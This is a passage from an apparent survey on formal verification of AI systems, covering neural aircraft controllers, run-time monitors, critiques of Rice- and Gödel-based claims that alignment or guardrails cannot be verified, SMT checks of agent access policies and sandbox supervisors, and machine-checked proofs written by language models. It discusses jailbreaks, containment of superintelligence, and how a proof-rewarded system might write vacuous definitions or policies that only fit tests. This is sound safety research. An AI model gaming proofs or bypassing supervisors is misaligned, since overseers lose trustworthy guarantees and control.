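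Ordinary ReLU verifiers accept only linear conditions, so Teuber and colleagues built a tool that first replaces the products with linear approximations. When the verifier reports a counterexample, the tool checks the exact condition on the whole region of inputs that share its activation pattern, where the network is linear. The formula for this check has a variable for each input but none for the hidden units, so the check's worst-case time is doubly exponential only in the number of inputs, which is small for most controllers.

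They applied the method to networks for a later version of the aircraft collision avoidance system, with six hidden layers of 45 units. They assumed that the other aircraft flies level, and they ignored the advisory "clear of conflict". The system has a separate network for each previous advisory. The networks used after "do not climb" and "do not descend" are safe forever from any state in the invariant, and each proof took about 20 minutes. The other six are unsafe. In one case, the network issued an advisory to climb and then one to descend, and the aircraft nearly collided six seconds later. The tool took 4 to 5.5 hours per network to list all the unsafe regions, which numbered between 5,259 and 49,428. When the other aircraft did not fly level, a partial search found counterexamples even for the two networks that had been proved safe for level flight.

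Approximation alone would not have proved the "do not climb" network safe, because it produced false counterexamples that only the exact check could rule out. In another test, a network that steered an airship in wind performed very well on average but was unsafe in large parts of its input space, because it could not handle some unlikely gusts.

These networks have 270 ReLU units, far fewer than those in the verification competition, but the proofs cover the whole range of inputs rather than a small region around one picture. The approach also requires a proved envelope. Envelopes can also be proved for road traffic, and *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) applies the same theorem prover to a neural car controller.

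### When the environment model is wrong

A proof about a closed loop holds only for the environment that was modelled. Akintunde and colleagues assume that the other aircraft never climbs or descends and that the pilot always chooses one of a few accelerations. In the lane example, if the wind can push the vehicle by 0.5 instead of 0.4, |x| can get arbitrarily close to 1 and the proof of |x| ≤ 0.8 no longer applies. A stronger verifier would not help, because the proof is correct and the error is in the model of the environment.

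An engineer can weaken the assumptions, for example by proving safety for |w| ≤ 0.5, but the controller may not be safe under the added conditions, even if they rarely or never occur. The engineer can instead check the assumptions while the system runs. In the lane example, a monitor can calculate w = x′ − x − u from two successive positions and the steering correction, and raise an alarm if |w| exceeds 0.4. If there has been no alarm, every step so far has matched the model, so the proof covers all of them.

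ModelPlex was designed for run-time checks of this kind. A monitor built from its formulas can also test each action of an unverified network and replace a forbidden action with a safe one, such as full braking. The network then doesn't need to be verified, but the replacements may often interrupt normal operation. Proving in advance that the network obeys the envelope shows that no interruptions will be needed while the model holds.

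A monitor detects a violation only after it has happened. If the vehicle is at 0.8 when a gust of 0.5 arrives, it reaches 0.9 before the alarm sounds. That is acceptable if the road's edge is at 1 and a fallback controller can take over from 0.9, but not if the edge is at 0.85. The designer therefore needs a margin between the invariant and danger, and a fallback that works when the original assumptions have failed.

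Measurement errors reduce that margin. If each measured position can be off by up to 0.05, the calculated w can be off by up to 0.1, so the monitor has to raise the alarm at 0.3 to catch every gust above 0.4. It will therefore sometimes raise the alarm when nothing is wrong. The network also steers by the measured position, so the measurement error can add up to 0.025 to the disturbance. The smallest invariant of the form |x| ≤ c then grows from c = 0.8 to c = 0.85.

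## Arguments from Rice's theorem that alignment cannot be verified

Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that no algorithm can decide any non-trivial property of what arbitrary programs compute. Since 2021, several papers have used his theorem, or related ones by Gödel and Trakhtenbrot, to argue that nobody can verify that an advanced AI system is aligned, meaning it behaves as people intend. The theorems are correct, but like all undecidability results, they leave open whether someone can prove a particular system safe.

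### The theorem and its conditions

Every program computes a function from inputs to outputs, which is undefined for any input on which the program runs forever. A property of such functions is non-trivial if some programs compute functions that have it and others compute functions that lack it. Rice's theorem states that, for every non-trivial property, no algorithm can take an arbitrary program and decide whether its function has the property.

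*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) gives the standard proof, a reduction from the halting problem. An algorithm that could decide whether any program has the property "never outputs the word 'attack'" would also solve the halting problem. To find out whether a program p halts on an input w, one could write a program q that ignores its own input, runs p on w, and then outputs "attack". Since q outputs "attack" if p halts on w and outputs nothing if p runs forever, checking whether q has the property would show whether p halts on w.

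The same construction works for every non-trivial property. Suppose the function undefined everywhere has the property, and choose a program r whose function lacks it. On input y, let q run p on w, discard the result, and then run r on y. If p halts on w, q computes the same function as r and lacks the property. Otherwise, q's function is undefined everywhere and has it. If the function undefined everywhere lacks the property, choose an r whose function has it, and the same argument works with the answers swapped.

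The theorem has three conditions, and each leaves room for verification:

- **The algorithm must accept arbitrary programs.** The proof needs programs like q, which hide a halting problem in front of the behaviour in question. A verifier for a class that excludes such programs may be possible.
- **The property must concern input-output behaviour.** Whether a program's text contains an instruction that opens a network connection is decidable by reading the text. If that instruction is the only way to connect, a program without it will never connect, so a decidable property of the text can guarantee a property of the behaviour. Running time is also outside the theorem. To decide whether a program halts on input 0 within a million steps, one can simply run it.
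- **The algorithm must always stop with the correct answer.** A sound verifier that sometimes answers "unknown" is compatible with Rice's theorem.

### Predicting harm

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues apply the reduction to harm. They ask for an algorithm that takes a program R and a description D of the world, and decides whether running R on D will harm humans. For any Turing machine T and input I, they write a program that simulates T on I and then calls a routine named HarmHumans. The simulation is harmless, so the program harms humans exactly when T halts on I. Because no algorithm can decide halting for every T and I, no algorithm can predict harm for every program and input.

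Alfonseca and colleagues extend the argument from arbitrary programs to a superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligent program must be able to simulate any other program and that its language includes HarmHumans. They conclude that nobody can contain such a system, meaning that no control can stop every harmful run and allow every harmless one.

The ability to simulate any program doesn't make a system's safety undecidable. An interpreter that can only write its results to a log can simulate every Turing machine, but it never calls HarmHumans, and a reader can see this from its code. Alfonseca and colleagues rely on the difference between simulating a program and acting on the world in their own proof, where they treat the simulation of T as harmless.

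The argument from Rice's theorem is stronger for an agent that carries out any program in its input, including the program's effects on the world. For this one fixed agent, no algorithm can decide which inputs lead to harm.

The best-known reply is *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). It points out that engineers study particular programs, not arbitrary ones. Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Similarly, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is entirely predictable. As for agents that run any program they receive, CSER replies that designers could build an AI that doesn't execute arbitrary subroutines, and that even an AI that surpasses humans at all their routine tasks wouldn't need to do so. CSER accepts that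 complex programs may be unpredictable in practice and calls this a great potential source of risk.

*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* infers from the theorems of Gödel and Turing that sufficiently powerful AI models will behave unpredictably. The distinction between particular and arbitrary programs is also a reply to this argument.

Alfonseca and colleagues also state that predicting harm requires simulating the program. This is false in general, because an inductive invariant can prove that a loop always stays safe without unrolling it. They dismiss formal verification because it handles only restricted classes of programs, whereas a superintelligence would use a language that can express any program. But CSER mentions that engineers have verified the implementation of an operating system, and programmers normally write operating systems in such languages.

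Alfonseca and colleagues allow for approximate solutions with a small error rate, but they don't mention that all the errors can be false alarms. A control that blocks every run it cannot prove harmless never permits harm, though it must sometimes block a harmless run. How often it does so depends on the programs it receives and cannot be estimated from Rice's theorem.

### Finite memory and guaranteed halting

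A real computer has finite memory, so its behaviour is decidable in principle. With M bits of memory, it has 2ᴹ possible states. If it receives no input and is still running after 2ᴹ steps, it must have repeated a state and will loop forever. A second computer can check this with roughly twice the memory, using M bits to simulate the first and M bits to count steps.

The obstacle is time, since even for M = 100, counting to 2¹⁰⁰ at a billion steps per second takes about 40 trillion years. The number of possible states of a laptop with 8 gigabytes of memory has about 20 billion digits. The finite-memory reply refutes the claim that verification is logically impossible, but it gives no usable method for a large system.

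Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, look for a practical way to restrict the class of systems. They define alignment by a judge function, a program that labels each output of a model as acceptable or not. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide for an arbitrary model whether all its outputs are acceptable. They conclude that designers should build models from parts already proved to have the desired property, using operations that preserve it. For example, if the outputs of two networks always lie between 0 and 1, so does their average. The journal version, *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), keeps the theorem, and its title refers to the proposed remedy.

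One of their designs checks each output instead of verifying the model. Before release, a judge function replaces any unacceptable output with a harmless default. If the model and the judge always halt, every released output is acceptable by the judge's standard. Melo and colleagues say that the main difficulty is writing the judge function. A judge that checks one output at a time can also miss harm that builds up over several. Großmann cites a finding that individually safe responses can reveal harmful information when combined.

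Melo and colleagues also claim that once a system is certain to halt, its other properties become decidable, but this needs a further condition. For any program p, let q take a number n, run p for n steps, and output "attack" if p has halted by then and "OK" otherwise. The program q halts on every input, but it outputs "attack" for some n exactly when p halts. Therefore no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program of this kind ever outputs "attack".

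If the input also has a fixed length of L bits, the problem is decidable, because a program can test all 2ᴸ inputs. The feedforward networks that Melo and colleagues use as their example meet both conditions. They suggest keeping the number of states to be checked near 2⁸⁰ rather than 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. A supercomputer that checked a billion billion states per second would take two weeks to check 2⁸⁰ states.

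Melo and colleagues propose two ways to make an agent halt. A counter outside the model can stop it after a fixed number of steps, whatever the model does. Or the agent's objective can be R(s) − C(t), where R(s) is the reward for reaching state s and C(t) is a penalty that grows with time until it exceeds every possible reward. This objective makes stopping the better choice, but it guarantees halting only if the agent pursues it. The counter is the safer design because it does not depend on whether a trained model pursues its intended objective, which is the problem Melo and colleagues set out to solve.

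Gumbau Mezquita objects that even if every finite machine is decidable, Trakhtenbrot's theorem rules out an algorithm that certifies safety across all finite hardware configurations. A developer, however, needs a guarantee only for the machines in use, whose size has a known limit. Some sentences, such as the one about flagged accounts in payment networks, also have a proof that covers every size.

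### Sound, general and fast

Agarwal (2026), in *On the Formal Limits of Alignment Verification*, argues that a verifier can have any two of the following properties, but not all three:

- **Soundness:** it never certifies a misaligned system.
- **Generality:** it certifies every aligned system, and its certificates cover an unlimited set of inputs.
- **Tractability:** it runs in time polynomial in the size of the system.

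One of Agarwal's arguments is that a sound and general verifier has to solve a problem that is NP-hard for ReLU networks and undecidable for transformers that can simulate any Turing machine. This is correct and, unless P equals NP, is enough to prove the whole trilemma. But it is a worst-case result, so a fast verifier might still succeed on most networks that people train.

Another argument starts from the fact that swapping two units in a hidden layer, along with their weights, changes a network's internal representation but none of its outputs. Agarwal assumes that one of these two networks may be aligned and the other misaligned, in which case a verifier that gives both the same verdict would be wrong about one of them. But the theorem also assumes that alignment depends only on the function a network computes, and both networks compute the same function, so no definition of alignment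 can meet both assumptions. The evidence Agarwal cites, such as game-playing agents that learned the wrong goal, concerns systems that behave alike in training but differently elsewhere, whereas networks with swapped units behave alike on every input.

The remaining argument is that a fast verifier can examine only finitely many inputs, so a system could behave well on those and badly on others. Gumbau Mezquita proves a similar theorem about systems that change over time. If the tests at stage t are the inputs from 0 to t, and version t of the system answers these correctly and all larger inputs wrongly, then every version passes all its tests but is unsafe.

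Both arguments are valid for testers who only see outputs, but a verifier can also read the weights. For the small ReLU network in the example above, interval bounds prove in a single pass that the output is at most 2 for infinitely many inputs. A verifier with a polynomial time limit can therefore prove a property for infinitely many inputs, contrary to Agarwal's assumption.

Agarwal later revised the paper and renamed it *No Certificate for Alignment*. The new subtitle refers to two independent impossibilities instead of three. Großmann's summary of the revision mentions the complexity and finite-evidence arguments, so Agarwal seems to have dropped the swapped-units argument. According to the subtitle, the revision also describes the best achievable trade-offs between guarantees, which Agarwal had called the central open problem in the first version.

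Limiting the inputs to a bounded region is not enough to make sound verification fast for ReLU networks of varying size. The verifier must also be allowed to answer "unknown", because the exact problem is still NP-complete on a bounded region.

### Gödel's theorem and jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets an AI system to produce something its guardrails should block. In June 2026 NIST, the US standards institute, announced a mathematical proof that "there is no finite set of guardrails that is universally robust" against such prompts. Vassilev (2025) gives the proof in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, and *IEEE Security & Privacy* published Vassilev's article in May 2026.

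The main theorem is that for any checker of proofs there is a true statement that the checker cannot confirm, whatever proof it receives. Vassilev adapts Gregory Chaitin's 1974 version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, in which the true statement has the form "every program that outputs x is longer than n bits". The proof has four steps:

1. Only finitely many programs have at most n bits, so they output only finitely many strings. For every other string x, the statement is true.
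2. Suppose the checker could confirm the statement for some x. A search program could then go through all strings and all proofs, and output the first x for which the checker accepts a proof.
3. The search program has a fixed part plus the number n. If the fixed part takes 10,000 bits, then for n = 1,000,000 the whole program takes about 10,020 bits.
4. The search program would then output x, although it is much shorter than n bits. This contradicts the statement that the checker confirmed, so a checker that accepts only correct proofs can never confirm such a statement.

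In Vassilev's version, x is a forbidden prompt. The unprovable statement is about how long a program must be to output x, not whether x is forbidden or whether a guardrail would block it. Vassilev defines the forbidden prompts as those that the policy "deems unacceptable and blocks", so by definition none of them gets through. Vassilev concludes in the surrounding text that some prompt will always evade the guardrails, but this doesn't follow from the theorem.

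A filter that blocks every prompt is a counterexample to that conclusion. There are also truths about program length that its checker cannot prove, but no prompt gets past it. A less drastic system could accept only prompts from a fixed list of a hundred questions. Vassilev argues that finitely many rules cannot cope with the endless ambiguity of language, but a single rule, such as "block every prompt of more than 100 characters", can classify infinitely many prompts. The hard problem is to block all harmful prompts while allowing nearly all useful ones, and the theorem includes no condition on usefulness.

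Vassilev also states the theorem for systems with a limited context window. In the case where the statement about x is false, the checker does not confirm it, and the proof mistakenly counts this as an example of an unprovable truth.

The conclusion may still be right about today's chatbots. Vassilev cites experiments in which prompt attacks on language-model agents succeeded almost every time. Großmann cites a more relevant theorem, by Sarah Ball and colleagues, who construct language models for which no efficient filter can distinguish harmful prompts from benign ones. The experiments are enough, without Gödel's theorem, to justify NIST's recommendation that developers constantly search for new attacks, update their guardrails and prepare to recover from successful attacks.

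Gumbau Mezquita uses Gödel's theorem more directly, to argue that for any consistent axioms for arithmetic, some safe programs can't be proved safe. Poonen's argument about axioms, described above, supports this for undecidable families of programs, but it doesn't identify any trained system as one of these programs.

### Systems that change themselves

Gumbau Mezquita also asks whether a certificate still holds after a program modifies itself. He models one step of self-modification as a computable function Φ that maps each program to its successor. He proves that, under certain conditions on Φ, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the program and its successor are either both safe or both unsafe. He concludes that no algorithm can predict whether a system known to be safe will remain safe after its next change, and that lasting certificates are possible only for systems whose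 behaviour has stopped changing.

His own example contradicts this conclusion. In it, a program is "safe" if it halts on every input, and its successor keeps only the answer for input 0 and runs forever on all other inputs, so the successor is never safe. A program and its successor therefore have the same status exactly when the program is unsafe, which is undecidable because halting on every input is undecidable. But if a program is known to be safe, it is trivial to predict that its successor will be unsafe.

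A different construction does show that predicting the successor's safety can be undecidable. For each program p, let an agent answer "OK" to everything and then replace itself with the program described above, which runs p for n steps and outputs "attack" if p has halted. Each agent is safe at first, but its successor is safe exactly when p never halts, so no algorithm can predict the successor's safety for every agent in the family.

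A designer can avoid the problem by restricting the changes. Suppose version t of a system outputs the smaller of 1 and fₜ(x), where the system may rewrite the function fₜ freely as long as fₜ always halts. The system's behaviour can keep changing forever, but its output never exceeds 1. More generally, a designer can use a fixed program that accepts a new version only if it comes with a safety proof the program can check. Gumbau Mezquita discusses this option and notes that it prevents the agent from taking safe actions whose proofs are too complex. He would not call such a restricted system general, so his claim that a general system cannot have a lasting certificate depends partly on how he defines "general".

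He also argues that one AI cannot solve the problem by supervising another. In his view, a supervisor that can audit a general AI must be equally general, so it needs a supervisor of its own, and so on without end. This argument doesn't apply to checking proofs, which is much easier than finding them. The proof assistant Lean could check a proof of the Riemann hypothesis without being able to discover one. A very capable AI could search for a safety proof while a small, fixed program checks it.

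### When restrictions fail in practice

A proof for a restricted class is useful only if the deployed system stays in that class. Melo and colleagues point out that a language model that always halts can become part of an agent that doesn't, because the agent's software calls the model in a loop. They add that the most autonomous agents write and run their own code, and that some methods for improving reasoning make a model continue past the point where it would otherwise stop. An agent that saves notes in files also has more memory than its context window, so a proof that assumes a limited context may not cover it.

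CSER's suggestion that an AI need not run arbitrary programs is therefore hard to apply to coding agents, whose main task is to write and run programs. Designers can still restrict what those programs can affect, as with the interpreter that can only write to a log. The guarantee then depends on the software that enforces the restriction.

Gumbau Mezquita notes that if a self-modifying agent switches to a new version before the check is finished, the new version runs for a while without a certificate. The old version can continue until the check is complete, but this delays every improvement.

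The comparison with ordinary software engineering also has a weakness. CSER observes that programmers can write code to be easier to verify, but training usually selects weights for performance, without any check that the resulting network has a short safety proof. Proving the network safe may therefore be impractical, though not because of Rice's theorem, since verifying a fixed network with bounded inputs is decidable. Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, as with the robust image classifiers above, but these networks lose some accuracy.

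### From verification to alignment itself

In a position paper of November 2026, Großmann uses these limits to argue that alignment is the wrong goal, claiming that it is not well defined, is not solvable, and would not be sufficient for a safe society. Only the claim about solvability relies on undecidability and complexity. Großmann maintains that a general guarantee depends on the worst case, which these theorems describe.

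That is reasonable for a test that must work on every system. But solving alignment might only require building one capable system together with a proof about it, and none of the theorems rules this out. Großmann discusses a research programme that aims to do this, *Guaranteed Safe AI*, which combines a model of the world, a safety specification and a verifier. Its guarantees depend on the world model being accurate, which Großmann considers a strong assumption in an open environment. This objection is more serious than the one from undecidability, because a wrong model can invalidate a proof even when verification is easy.

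Großmann also argues that rare failures add up when many people use a system. If a system fails once in a million uses, a billion uses produce about a thousand failures. This argument requires no theorem about computation.

*The Alignment Trap* (2025) goes further and claims that no system can be both AI and safety-critical, on the grounds that AI is by definition meant for domains where nobody can list all the cases. The aircraft networks that Teuber and colleagues proved safe for level flight are a counterexample, unless AI is defined to exclude them. The paper also recommends limiting AI systems' capabilities so that verification remains feasible, which assumes that some AI systems can be verified.

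### Checking an impossibility claim

These questions help to assess a claim that some theorem T shows AI safety to be impossible:

1. Which systems does T cover? If it covers all programs, look for an argument that the deployed system is as hard to verify as the programs in the proof.
2. What exactly is undecidable or unprovable? Write the statement out in full and check that it concerns harm, and not something else such as program length.
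3. Does T require an answer in every case? If so, a sound verifier that sometimes answers "unknown" is still possible.
4. Can the verifier read the code and weights, or only observe outputs?
5. Does the deployed system have limits on its input, memory and running time, and can its files, tools or successors get around them?
6. Does T establish impossibility or only a high worst-case cost? For a cost, ask how large the system is and how existing tools perform on similar ones.
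7. Does a trivial system, such as a program that prints one fixed sentence or a filter that blocks everything, satisfy T's assumptions but not the conclusion? If it does, the argument needs another premise.

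## What is proved about language-model agents and the software around them

No existing tool can prove much about what a language model with hundreds of billions of weights will write. Proofs about what a transformer computes exist so far only for very small transformers. But a language model acts only through other software. To read a file or contact a website, it writes a request, known as a tool call, which another program carries out or refuses. Engineers can prove which requests a policy allows, whatever the model writes, and can prove that some programs are free of certain bugs.

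### Access policies as formulas

An access policy is a list of rules for allowing or refusing requests. The rules usually refer to a few attributes, such as the host to be contacted, the port (a numbered channel on that host) and whether the request reads or writes. The rules contain no loops, so a program can translate the policy into a quantifier-free formula that is true of exactly the requests the policy allows.

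Suppose an agent can reach two hosts, docs and bank, through ports 22, 80 and 443. The old policy allows docs on ports 80 and 443, and bank only on port 443, which normally carries encrypted traffic:

O(h, p) = (h = docs ∧ (p = 80 ∨ p = 443)) ∨ (h = bank ∧ p = 443).

Someone replaces it with a shorter rule that allows everything except port 22:

N(h, p) = (p ≠ 22).

Does the new policy allow any request the old one refused? This is called a containment query, and as a sentence it is

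∃h ∃p (N(h, p) ∧ ¬O(h, p)).

An SMT solver can check by cases whether the new policy allows any request that the old one did not. The new policy requires p to be 80 or 443. If h is docs, the old policy already allowed both. If h is bank, the old policy allowed 443 but not 80. The solver returns "satisfiable" with the request h = bank, p = 80, which would send banking data over a port that is normally unencrypted. If the engineer adds a rule that forbids bank on port 80, the solver returns "unsatisfiable", which proves that the new policy allows nothing that the old one did not.

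This example has only six possible requests, so anyone could check them by hand. Real policies use ranges of ports and patterns such as "any file whose path starts with /public", which match an unlimited number of strings. Solvers also have procedures for such ranges and patterns.

Amazon has used this method for years. In 2018 John Backes and colleagues described Zelkova, a tool that translates the access policies of Amazon's cloud customers into formulas and uses an SMT solver to compare them. By 2022 Amazon was answering a billion such queries a day. In 2024 Joseph Cutler and colleagues explained that Amazon's newer policy language, Cedar, is deliberately limited so that the translation is sound and complete. The analysis therefore reports only real problems and finds every problem of the kind it checks for. Amazon's AgentCore service uses Cedar to check the tool calls of AI agents.

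NVIDIA has a similar tool for its OpenShell software, which runs each agent in a sandbox, an environment with restricted access to everything outside it. A supervisor outside the agent's workload checks its network requests. For some types of traffic, the supervisor can allow a read and block a write through the same interface. It stores the real passwords and keys and uses them only after a request passes its checks. The GitHub user zredlined (2026) proposed a policy prover for OpenShell in April, based on the SMT solver Z3. The prover checks whether data can leave the sandbox and whether the agent can write where it should only read. It found both problems in a test on a sample policy.

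Such errors are easy to miss because they come from combinations of rules. *Policy Prover*, a guide to the tool, gives the example of a read-only file system that contains a folder with write access. Agents also write policies themselves, and Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) warns that an agent may write a policy that fits the existing tests but is badly wrong on other requests. Google addresses this with a framework, also built on Z3, for proving properties of policies written in its Common Expression Language.

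### What a policy verdict covers

A proof about a policy establishes which actions are possible, but not whether the permitted actions are wise. A policy that lets an agent pay invoices of up to £50 also lets it pay a fraudulent invoice for £49.

A limit on each request does not limit the total, since the agent could make a thousand payments. The supervisor can enforce a total of £500 by recording the amount T paid so far and allowing a payment of a only if T + a ≤ 500. The condition T ≤ 500 is an inductive invariant because it holds at the start, a permitted payment preserves it, and a refused payment leaves T unchanged. The guarantee holds for as long as the supervisor runs. The proof does not depend on the language model, so it remains valid after an update to the model or a successful jailbreak.

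Secrecy is harder to verify. Suppose an agent may read customer records and send queries to a search engine. It could put a customer's address in a query. A prover that treats every outgoing message as a possible leak will correctly report that data can leave, but it will report this for nearly every useful agent. A designer can forbid agents from having both permissions, or can accept the risk and rely on a filter that inspects messages, but the policy proof does not cover the filter.

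The verdict also assumes that the supervisor follows the policy and that the agent cannot bypass it. A bug in the supervisor could make these assumptions false, so the next step is to verify its code.

### Searching for proofs about programs

Most programs contain loops and use memory in complicated ways, so their behaviour can rarely be described in a decidable fragment. Rice's theorem rules out a procedure that decides a nontrivial property of behaviour for every program, but a computer can still search for a proof about a particular program. The search may never end, but if it finds a proof, a computer can check it in a finite number of steps.

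SMT solvers can do part of the search. However, a presentation by the organisation behind the proof assistant Lean (Lean, 2026) reports that whole-program proofs that relied on the solver Z3 were too brittle, because small edits to the code broke them. In a proof assistant, the proof's author writes out the steps and a small program, called the kernel, checks them. Writing out the steps used to take experts years. The operating-system kernel seL4 has only about 8,700 lines of C, but proving that it meets its specification took roughly 20 person-years.

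Language models have made machine-checked proofs much easier to write. The models often make mistakes, but Kleppmann points out in *Prediction* (2025) that it doesn't matter if they "hallucinate nonsense" in a proof, because the checker rejects it and the model has to try again. An untrusted system can therefore produce a trustworthy proof, provided the checker's kernel is correct and people have chosen the right theorem to prove.

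### Proofs for 123 open-source libraries

The largest demonstration so far is Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), a collaboration with the verification company Theorem. It starts from fuzz tests, small programs that feed a library many generated inputs to see whether any crashes it. A fuzz test can find a crash but can't show that there are none. Claude turned this kind of test into a theorem about every input.

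EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports proofs that 239 test programs, built from 123 libraries, exit normally on any input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a condition that a programmer has written into the code as a check). The work took a few weeks, and the kernel of the proof assistant Rocq checked every proof.

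Nobody could test every permitted input, since their number has more than 150 million digits. The proofs instead reason about all inputs together.

Claude's proofs are very long. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) puts the total at about 180 million lines, with about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, or over 30 lines per instruction. By comparison, the 2005 Rocq proof of the four-colour theorem, a landmark in its time, is about 60,000 lines long, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026). Nobody needs to read Claude's proofs, because the kernel checks them.

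Failed proof attempts also revealed bugs. OpenNET reports that Claude found and fixed hundreds that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in the widely used libexpat library. For those programs, the theorem covers only the repaired code, so users still running the old version have no guarantee. Claude found no proof for some other programs, and Anthropic is publishing their specifications. Those programs may have bugs, or their proofs may just be hard to find.

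The theorems are about compiled programs for RISC-V processors, running as a single thread under a model of Linux with a fixed amount of memory. Because they are about compiled code, a compiler bug can't invalidate them. But, as Anthropic acknowledges, most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors and link them to a different standard library, glibc. The theorems also cover only the functions that the test programs call.

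The security company Zellic is trying to close part of this gap. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, presents what Zellic believes is the first published proof about the complete run of an x86 program with glibc. Using x86 and glibc makes the proof much harder. Glibc's routine for comparing two strings takes 316 instructions on the chosen processor, compared with 14 in the simpler library on RISC-V. The theorem assumes one specific processor and no outside interference with the program. It also allows the program to crash before its main part begins.

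A program that never crashes can still do the wrong thing. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines a logic bug as behaviour that conflicts with the implicit rules for how software should work, and notes that such bugs rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect. A supervisor that approves a forbidden request has a logic bug, and a proof that the supervisor never crashes wouldn't rule it out. The theorem that matters for a supervisor is that it forwards a request only if the policy allows it. This theorem requires a formal description of both the policy language and the processor.

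### Signal's messaging code

A proof about cryptographic software has to show more than that the software won't crash. In *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (November 2026), Kohli and Chaudhuri introduced AlphaProof Code, a Google DeepMind system of AI agents that write proofs in Lean, and applied it to the core protections of the messaging app Signal.

The agents proved, under stated assumptions about the underlying cryptography, that messages stay confidential and authentic. They also proved forward secrecy, which means that stealing current keys doesn't expose earlier messages, and that security can recover after such a theft. These results concern attackers with ordinary computers. A separate proof, in a more abstract model of cryptography, covers the secrecy of the initial handshake against an attacker with a future quantum computer.

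EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports that the proofs cover only a small command-line program linked to Signal's library and compiled for one family of ARM processors. They apply to conversations between two people and leave out key generation. If an attacker could predict the keys, the messages would not be secret even though the theorems would still be true.

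The project took four weeks and produced about 6.5 million lines of proof. The proofs depend on about 26,000 lines of definitions, which specify what security means and what each machine instruction does. Lean can't check these definitions against anything, so an error in them could make the proofs worthless. According to the announcement quoted in *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* (Schneier, 2026), human experts reviewed every specification, and the agents then flagged 1% of the codebase for a second look.

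The researchers also tested the specification by restoring two bugs that Signal had fixed long ago. In each case, a machine-checked proof showed that the faulty program violates one of the security theorems. This is good evidence that the theorems aren't vacuous, but it doesn't show that the specification would exclude every unknown bug.

### How a correct proof can establish the wrong thing

A checked proof establishes that a theorem follows from certain definitions and assumptions. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for the verification company Runtime Verification, argue in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that such a proof leaves open whether the formal model matches the program and whether the theorem expresses what people want.

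They illustrate the second with an example from a benchmark called FaithformBench. A tool had to translate a deliberately false claim into Lean, namely that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The correct value is 9 × 5 = 45. The tool wrote

∀x (3ˣ = 5 → 3ˣ⁺² = 51),

with x ranging over the natural numbers. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the condition is never met and the sentence is true. Lean would accept a proof of it. Over the real numbers the same sentence is false.

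A safety theorem can be vacuously true. "If the supervisor receives a well-formed request, it never leaks a key" is provable for any supervisor if the definition of "well-formed" accidentally excludes every request. A system rewarded for finished proofs has an incentive to write such definitions, because changing the theorem is often easier than fixing the program. An engineer can guard against this by proving that at least one ordinary request meets the definition.

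Formal models of programs can be wrong too. Researchers asked Claude to specify how the database etcd keeps its copies consistent. The specification passed every automated check, but it essentially restated the textbook algorithm and had little to do with etcd's code. Across leading language models, such specifications scored nearly 100% on syntax and about 46% on agreement with the real program. In another study, an agent's translations of graduate-level mathematics into Lean compiled 89.5% of the time but were faithful only 60.5% of the time. These figures come second-hand from Tolmach and Klaus, whose company sells specification work, but the DeepMind team's decision to have people review every specification is also consistent with automated checks missing such errors.

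The two large projects avoid much of the first problem by working on compiled code. The theorem is about the file that the computer runs, so nobody has to trust an AI's summary of the program. The projects still depend on a model of the processor, but engineers can reuse one such model for thousands of programs, and each use is a chance to notice an error in it. Another method is to run a formal model and the real program on many generated inputs and compare the results. Amazon tests the program that makes Cedar's decisions this way, against a model written in Lean.

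Mathematicians can sometimes check the statement that was proved against an independent statement of the theorem. When agents from Anthropic wrote a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, a separate program confirmed that the statement they had proved matches the one in Lean's standard mathematical library. No library contains a statement of "this agent does no harm" to use in such a check.

### Compact proofs about transformers

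None of these proofs is about what the language model computes. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues tried to prove something about a transformer itself. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out from a network's weights which algorithm it has learned. They reasoned that someone who understands the algorithm should be able to write a shorter proof that it works.

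The main task was to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The trained models were transformers with a single attention head and no feedforward layer. The aim was to prove a lower bound on accuracy, the share of all possible inputs that a model gets right. The length of a proof was the amount of computation needed to check it.

Brute force means running the model on all 64⁴ = 16,777,216 inputs. It gives the exact accuracy, which was above 99.9% on average. But the number of runs grows exponentially with the length of the input, and an input of ten numbers would require 64¹⁰ runs, more than 10¹⁸.

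The models had learned a simple method in which the attention head gives more weight to larger numbers and the rest of the network copies the number with the most weight to the output. A shorter proof uses this to check many inputs together. It groups them by a few features, such as the largest number and the last number, and calculates the worst result the remaining numbers could cause. If the model is right even then, it is right on the whole group. Otherwise, the proof counts the doubtful inputs as errors, so the bound stays correct but may be lower than the model's true accuracy.

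Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on 151 trained models. Strategies whose computation grows with the cube of the number of possible values, here 64³ = 262,144, guaranteed an accuracy above 90%. Strategies that needed less computation guaranteed around 80% or much less. Those that needed the least replace the model's weight matrices with simpler ones and add a bound for the difference. Each difference looks like random noise that would largely cancel out in a real calculation, but a proof has to allow for it all adding up in the worst direction, and these allowances accumulate from one step to the next.

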